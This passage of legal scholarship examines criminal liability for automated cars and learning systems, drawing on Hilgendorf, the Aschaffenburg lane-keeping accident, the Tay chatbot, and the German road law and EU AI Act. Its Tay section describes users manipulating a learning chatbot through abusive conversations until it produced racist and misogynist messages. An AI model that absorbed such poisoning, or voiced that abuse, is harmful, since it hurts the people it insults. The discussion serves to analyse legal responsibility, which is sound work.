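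The objection also applies to Hilgendorf, since he too relies on the airbag example. It does not refute him, because a court can compare the accident figures of two fleets already on the road without having predicted every accident. But no such figures exist before a new system goes on sale, so the manufacturer's claim that it will be safer is a prediction.

In *Automatisiertes Fahren als Herausforderung für Ethik und Rechtswissenschaft* (2020), Hilgendorf lists how much risk a society will accept on its roads among the questions still to be answered. If neither parliament nor a licensing authority has set a level, a criminal court has to set one after someone has died, when the biases that Prittwitz described are likely to be strongest.

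### The Aschaffenburg case

An accident in southern Germany tested the argument. Hilgendorf wrote about it in 2018 in the *Deutsche Richterzeitung*, a journal for judges, and Geisberger quotes the facts from a lecture Hilgendorf gave in 2019. A man was driving a car with a lane-keeping system, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. As he reached a small town, he had a stroke and lost consciousness with his hands still on the wheel. The car drifted to the right and would normally have stopped in some bushes, but the system steered it back onto the road. The car continued for another 1.5 kilometres and hit a family, killing a young mother and her child and injuring the father.

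The driver's liability is the easier question. An unconscious person does not act in the sense of criminal law, so the driver could have been negligent only before he lost consciousness, for example by setting out despite warning signs of a stroke. Nothing in the published facts suggests that he did.

The first steps of the negligence test count against the people who designed the car. Two people died. Causation, which was difficult in the cases about sprays and wood preservatives, is simple here. The lane-keeping system steered the drifting car back into its lane, as it was designed to do. Without it, the car would have ended up in the bushes, if the reconstruction of the accident is correct. The harm was foreseeable in outline, since drivers sometimes lose consciousness.

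The case therefore depends on the duty of care. A check for hands on the wheel would not have detected a problem. Geisberger asks why the system was active in a built-up area, whether the manufacturer had analysed such situations, and what criteria the authorities had used to approve it. If a careful designer at the time would have added a feature that shut the system off in towns or stopped the car when the driver no longer responded, leaving it out was a breach. A prosecutor would then have to show that the feature would have saved the two victims, and identify the individual who should have insisted on it.

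The prosecutor closed the investigation on the grounds of social adequacy, the idea that conduct within the bounds of normal, accepted life is not criminal. The prosecutor stated that a safety system need not use every technical possibility. That is true, but it does not show that the designers were free to leave out the one that mattered here.

Under the permitted risk argument, the designers are not negligent if lane-keeping systems prevent more deaths than they cause and if no reasonable precaution available at the time would have dealt with an unconscious driver. The argument would not excuse a second accident of the same kind, because after the first the company knows of the danger and has to look for a remedy.

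### Bystanders and programmed collisions

The mother and child had not bought the car and gained nothing from its lane-keeping system that afternoon. Hilgendorf's comparison with seat belts is weakest here, because a belt that injures someone usually injures the person it was meant to protect, whereas a car that returns to the road may protect its occupants by endangering people on foot. Anyone who writes about risk and responsibility in automated driving, as Gless and Janal (2016) do, has to explain why pedestrians should bear a danger for the occupants' sake.

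One reply is that pedestrians also benefit if automated cars run over fewer people than human drivers do. The federal ethics commission on automated driving, on which Hilgendorf sat, took a similar position in its report of June 2017. It considered approval defensible only if a system promised to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. But the balance can be positive even if the system shifts risk from occupants to pedestrians. For example, a system that saves 90 occupants a year but kills 20 more pedestrians than before has a positive balance of 70 lives. To answer the objection, the manufacturer would have to show that the system does not increase the danger to people outside the car. If the danger does increase, the benefit to occupants is a poor reason to call the risk permitted.

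The argument is hardest to sustain when the software itself determines who gets hit. Hilgendorf imagines a car speeding towards three badly injured people lying on the road. It can avoid them only by killing a man leaning against a post at the roadside. German law justifies harm done in an emergency if the interest protected substantially outweighs the one sacrificed, but Hilgendorf agrees with the prevailing view that three lives do not outweigh one, so killing the man would remain unlawful. He nevertheless wants the software to keep the number of victims as low as possible, and reconciles this aim with the ban on killing the man by treating the wrong as a matter of degree. He describes an algorithm that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it, as a counterexample to the claim that numbers can never matter. He returned to the ban on offsetting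 lives in a longer article in 2018.

The ethics commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another and any selection by age, sex or physical condition, but it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be defensible. Permitted risk can support such programming up to a point. When the engineer writes the rule, nobody knows who will be lying on the road and who will be standing beside it, so a rule that minimises victims lowers the risk for everyone, as a better brake does. But at the moment of the accident, the car turns towards a particular man who was in no danger until then. The commission added that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people, and this man may well be one of them.

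## Learning machines and responsibility spread over many people

The lane-keeping system in the Aschaffenburg case worked as its engineers had intended. In 2018, Hilgendorf raised with Gelowicz the different case of a car that nobody had programmed wrongly but that taught itself bad behaviour after it left the factory. He published two essays on such learning systems that year. "Verantwortungsdiffusion und selbstlernende Systeme in der Industrie 4.0" is about diffuse responsibility in networked factories, which Germans call "Industry 4.0". The other essay, in a volume in honour of the former federal judge Thomas Fischer, proposes a new criminal offence.

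Responsibility is diffuse when so many people or systems contribute to a harm that blame is hard to fix on any one of them. The vote against recalling the leather sprays was an early, small example, involving four directors at one meeting. In *Kurze Beantwortung des Fragenkatalogs für das Fachgespräch*, his written answers to a Bundestag committee, Hilgendorf (2016) wrote that robots might soon download software from the cloud and upload it again in altered form, so that a "contaminated" algorithm could spread quickly around the world. If one of these robots then injured a factory worker, the fault might lie with a firm that had never heard of the factory.

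### What learning changes

Unlike a can of leather spray, a learning system may have changed between the day it was made and the day it hurts someone. Gleß and Weigend (2014), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, explain the difference by comparing three kinds of machine. The designer of a pocket calculator fixes both its inputs and how it processes them. An automatic lawnmower takes in data from its surroundings but processes them by fixed rules. An "intelligent agent" looks for patterns in the data, reacts to them, and stores the results for later decisions. Its designers cannot predict how it will behave in a particular situation or fully reconstruct afterwards why it behaved as it did. For example, the designers of a self-driving car may learn only from a series of accidents that it fails to recognise priority signs in certain light.

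This affects two steps of the negligence test. One is foreseeability, since the engineer can say that nobody could have expected this particular mistake. The other is the link between breach and result, because the prosecutor now has to know how a differently trained machine would have behaved. Fateh-Moghadam considers this second step the main difficulty of proof, because such systems are still largely black boxes. Computer simulations might help, though he warns against too much optimism.

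Hilgendorf's own theory of causation runs into the same trouble at its second step. It may be well established that a system trained on abusive conversations tends to become abusive, but that doesn't establish whether one person's messages contributed to one particular insult. In the directors' case, everyone knew that three votes were enough to block a recall, so one could list the groups of three to which each director belonged. But if a thousand people send a machine abusive messages, nobody knows whether six or six hundred of them would have been enough, or whether a given message had any effect.

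### The chatbot Tay

Hilgendorf's example is Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, which Microsoft put online in spring 2016. Some users manipulated it until it produced racist and misogynist messages. In a lecture in Munich (Hilgendorf 2018, in *Digitalisierung und Recht*), he changed the facts so that Tay insults a person, who suffers a physical shock and has to go to hospital. He named insult and bodily injury as possible offences and concluded that there was a "responsibility gap", meaning that nobody could be held criminally responsible for the harm.

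The lecture does not specify who the relevant people are. Suppose that one firm supplies the language component, a programmer at a second firm builds the learning mechanism, a third firm selects the training conversations and runs the bot, and a user teaches it to be abusive. The principle of trust allows people who share a task to rely on each other to be careful, unless something suggests that the others are not.

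| Person | Possible breach of duty | Whom this person may trust |
|---|---|---|
| Component supplier | Delivers an untested component, or does not tell the buyer that it picks up abusive language | The programmer, to test the finished bot, unless the supplier knows that no tests will take place |
| Programmer | Sets no limits on what the bot can learn, or releases it without checking how it reacts to abuse | The supplier's description of the component, until tests contradict it |
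| Operator | Chooses unsuitable training data, does not watch the bot, or leaves it online after complaints | The programmer's safeguards, until the first abusive messages appear |
| User | Trains the bot to insult people | Nobody, because the principle protects only those who are careful themselves |

Insult is a crime only if someone intends it, so the user is the most likely offender. Gleß and Weigend treat a person who deliberately sets up an agent to do harm like anyone else who uses a tool to do it. For the other three, the only realistic charge is negligent injury. None of them can rely on the bot to behave properly. As Fateh-Moghadam argues, a learning system is a source of danger, comparable to an animal, rather than a responsible person whom one may trust, and whoever runs it has to check continually what it is doing. The programmer can't count on anonymous users to behave well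 either. Hilgendorf pointed out in 2016 that people can manipulate learning algorithms by creating the right environment for them, and after Tay any developer of a public chatbot should have known this.

Several people can also be guilty at once. If the programmer skipped a test and the operator ignored complaints, each may have committed negligent injury, and neither can use the other's carelessness as an excuse. The term "responsibility gap" covers two different situations. In the first, all four people did everything the law could require of them and the bot still caused harm. The culpability principle then requires an acquittal, and Hilgendorf lists accepting the gap among the possible answers. In the second, someone was clearly careless, but nobody can prove that care would have prevented the insult. Most reform proposals make sense only as answers to this second situation.

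### Punishing the machine

Hilgendorf asked in the title of a 2012 essay whether robots can act culpably ("Können Roboter schuldhaft handeln?"). In 2016 he told the Bundestag committee that holding machines criminally responsible was incompatible with the basic values of German criminal law.

Gleß and Weigend examine the obstacles to punishing a robot. A crime requires an act. An older theory counts any willed bodily movement as an act, and a robot not under constant human control might qualify. Under the rival "final" theory, an act must express a purpose that the agent has set for itself, and a robot's movements do not. A crime also requires guilt, which presupposes the ability to judge one's own past decisions by an ethical standard. Gleß and Weigend imagine a delivery drone that receives penalty points for flying over hospitals and therefore chooses another route the next time. This would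 count as guilt only if a points system were equivalent to a conscience. Finally, punishment has to mean something to the offender. The drone's operator would pay its fine, and scrapping a machine that has no will to live is not a death penalty. A court in Basel condemned a cock to death in 1474 for laying an egg, but European law has long since stopped punishing animals.

These objections concern present machines, and Gleß and Weigend say that the question would have to be reopened if machines became self-aware. Fateh-Moghadam argues instead that the law itself decides who counts as a responsible person, so robots are not excluded merely because they lack free will or an inner life. For him, the question is whether punishing them would serve the purpose of criminal law. When a self-driving car kills someone, we may lose confidence in the technology, but the car has not defied a prohibition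 whose meaning it understood. When we say it should have braked, we are addressing the people who designed, programmed and approved it.

He also argues that holding a robot criminally responsible would make it harder to convict the operator. In civil law, recognising software as an agent can help the victim, because the operator may have to pay for its faults much as an employer pays for an assistant's. Criminal law, however, does not punish anyone for another's fault, and the robot's own responsible act would stand between the operator's conduct and the injury. The operator could still be guilty of negligence, but courts would have to divide the work into separate areas of responsibility, as they do for a surgeon and an anaesthetist. The operator could then invoke the principle of trust and claim to have relied on the robot.

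The argument's weak point is that a legislature could punish robots and still forbid operators to rely on them. But convicting a robot would then make no difference to the humans and would have no obvious purpose.

German scholars still write about the subject. Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, summarizes the literature as "currently" accepting no responsibility of AI; the quotation marks are Ibold's. Quarck's book on artificial intelligence in criminal law doctrine has a 53-page chapter on responsibility for AI and the diffusion of that responsibility, and a 90-page chapter on the responsibility of AI itself, according to a review by Spilgies (2026).

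### Liability without fault and penalties for companies

Even if neither the machine nor a careless human can be punished, Hilgendorf rules out punishing the manufacturer without proof of fault, as the culpability principle requires. He wants strict liability confined to civil law, and told the Bundestag committee that a welfare state could not simply leave injured people to bear their losses. The existing Product Liability Act would not have been enough for the Tay case, because it requires a defect and in his view Tay had none. He therefore considered extending strict liability to autonomous or particularly complex systems. A 2024 European directive has since brought software under product liability, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it also requires a defect.

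Another possibility is the "electronic person", a legal status under which the machine would owe the damages, for example from an insurance policy. The status is meant to compensate victims and has nothing to do with guilt. The European Parliament suggested considering it in 2017. Critics replied in an open letter in 2018 that the idea rested on a false belief that liability for such machines was impossible to prove. Hilgendorf thought the critics misjudged the liability problem and overrated the significance of the new status, which a legislature is free to create, but he still preferred wider strict liability.

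Penalties for companies come closer to punishment. Gleß and Weigend note that other countries impose them, and that they are meant to reach the people with an economic stake in the company, such as its shareholders. Those people may have known nothing about the product, which makes the penalty hard to reconcile with personal blame. In Germany, even a regulatory fine against a company normally requires that one of its managers committed an offence, and a federal bill on corporate sanctions lapsed in 2021. Such penalties would help where a firm was plainly at fault and only the individual is unknown. They would help less in the Tay example, because it is unclear which of three firms' contributions was decisive.

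### An offence of releasing an unsafe system

Hilgendorf's proposal in the Fischer volume addresses this doubt. It would punish anyone who puts a dangerous autonomous system on the market without sufficient safeguards if the system then causes harm. The harm would be an "objective condition of punishability", meaning that it must occur but the offender need not have intended or foreseen it.

The Criminal Code already treats brawls this way. Under section 231, anyone who takes part in a brawl is punishable if someone dies or is seriously injured, and the court does not have to find out who struck the blow. If the same approach applied to Tay, the prosecutor would have to prove that the programmer released the bot without adequate safeguards and that it injured someone, but would not have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the injury.

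Fateh-Moghadam objects that the proposal saves prosecutors less work than it seems to. They would still have to prove what amounts to negligence to show that the safeguards were insufficient, and would only be spared proving the link between breach and result. That link is often hard to prove against doctors too, yet nobody concludes that the law on medical negligence has an intolerable gap. In his view, dropping the requirement for learning systems would introduce a form of strict liability and remove a limit on liability for negligence.

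The comparison with doctors is good, but the charge of strict liability goes too far. The offender would be to blame for releasing an unsafe system, and the culpability principle is satisfied as long as the sentence reflects that act and not the death. The injury then limits the offence, because without it no one would be punished. In this respect Hilgendorf's proposal is milder than the abstract endangerment offences that Hassemer criticised. Its real weakness is the word "sufficient". A developer has to know before release which safeguards are enough, and that line is as vague as the limit of permitted risk.

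Hilgendorf was cautious. In the Munich lecture he raised the offence as a question and called it possible "in the long run", and in 2016 he had told the Bundestag committee that criminal law should be the last means to consider. Fateh-Moghadam would accept endangerment offences only for particular fields, for example an offence of selling autonomous care robots without a special licence. Ibold examines a general endangerment offence for AI products as an open question. Kızılırmak also puts an offence of placing dangerous products on the market first among the proposals for new law in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Würzburg thesis that Hilgendorf supervised.

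### Foreseeable unforeseeability

Without a new offence, courts have to work with ordinary negligence. Gleß and Weigend observe that a learning system's unpredictability can support opposite conclusions. Either its operator is never negligent, because the harm was unforeseeable, or the operator must expect anything, so all harm is foreseeable. They reject the first conclusion by comparing the operator to a zoo director who releases a tiger. The director cannot excuse the release to the person the tiger bites by saying that wild animals are unpredictable. Accepting such an excuse, they write, would intolerably diffuse responsibility between human and machine.

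Later writers call this "foreseeable unforeseeability", a phrase that appears in Gless and Wohlers's (2019) discussion of the liability of makers of "smart" products. It means that someone can know about a general danger without being able to predict any particular mistake.

If all harm is foreseeable, however, no one can escape liability by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, so liability depends on the duty of care. Gleß and Weigend adjust that duty to the usefulness of the machine and the seriousness of the danger. A company might be allowed to sell an adequately tested self-driving car even if it has stopped unexpectedly in a few rare situations. They would be stricter with toys and combat drones, whose social benefit they rate lower. Even the maker of a useful machine has a duty to monitor the product, and may have to recall it if harmful behaviour turns out to be more than a rare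 exception.

This fits the culpability principle better than the other models, since the court blames people for failing to act on a danger they knew about. It does not by itself solve the problem of many contributors. Gleß and Weigend use "operator" for manufacturers, programmers, sellers and users alike, and a court would have to separate their duties in the Tay case. The more recent books take up this task. Ibold treats the company's duties separately from those of the individuals within it, and Kızılırmak asks whether humans may rely on machines, machines on humans, and machines on each other. Kızılırmak also considers whether the law may permit a system's risks because of its benefits, which would leave nobody liable.

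### Who has to do what under the newer statutes

A legislature can reduce the confusion by assigning the duties in advance. Germany did so in July 2021 for vehicles that drive without a driver in approved areas, a reform on which Hilgendorf commented in the *JuristenZeitung* that year and again in an English essay in 2023. The Road Traffic Act now names three parties:

- The manufacturer must assess the risks, prove to the authorities that the vehicle's electronics are secure against attack, and train the people who will run it. If it discovers manipulation, it must report this and take countermeasures.
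- The keeper, who may be a company, must maintain the vehicle and make sure that someone performs the tasks of technical supervision.
- The technical supervisor does not drive, but must be able to switch the vehicle off from a distance. When the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule and proposes a manoeuvre, the supervisor has to assess the proposal before approving it.

This is more useful to a criminal court than the 2017 reform because it also spells out the manufacturer's duties. But the technical supervisor is by definition a natural person, whereas the manufacturer is usually a company in which the prosecutor must first find someone to accuse. The person nearest to the accident may therefore be the easiest to convict, even if someone in a development department made the decisive mistake years earlier.

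An American case shows that this concern is realistic. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its automated driving system was on. The prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver who was supposed to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The European Union's AI Act divides duties in a similar way for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and plan for human oversight. Companies that use the systems must follow the instructions, monitor how the systems operate and, where they control the input data, make sure the data are suitable. Most of these rules do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval procedure, but a court could use them in a case about a recruitment system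 or a medical device.

The Act's rules cannot replace the negligence test. Its sanctions are mainly fines, and breaking its rules does not by itself make anyone guilty of negligent injury. A missing technical document, for example, may have nothing to do with the accident. Kızılırmak discusses compliance with norms as an indicator that someone has met the duty of care. On this view, a provider who ignored a rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred will find it hard to claim to have been careful. Even a provider who followed every rule may still have overlooked an obvious danger.

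The Act's logging requirement may matter more in practice than its standards of care, because records of what a system did are the best evidence of which contribution led to the harm. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so prosecutors cannot count on the requirement yet. Until those duties apply, a court can use the Act's text as evidence of what experts consider prudent, but it can't treat a failure to follow the rules as a breach of a duty already in force.
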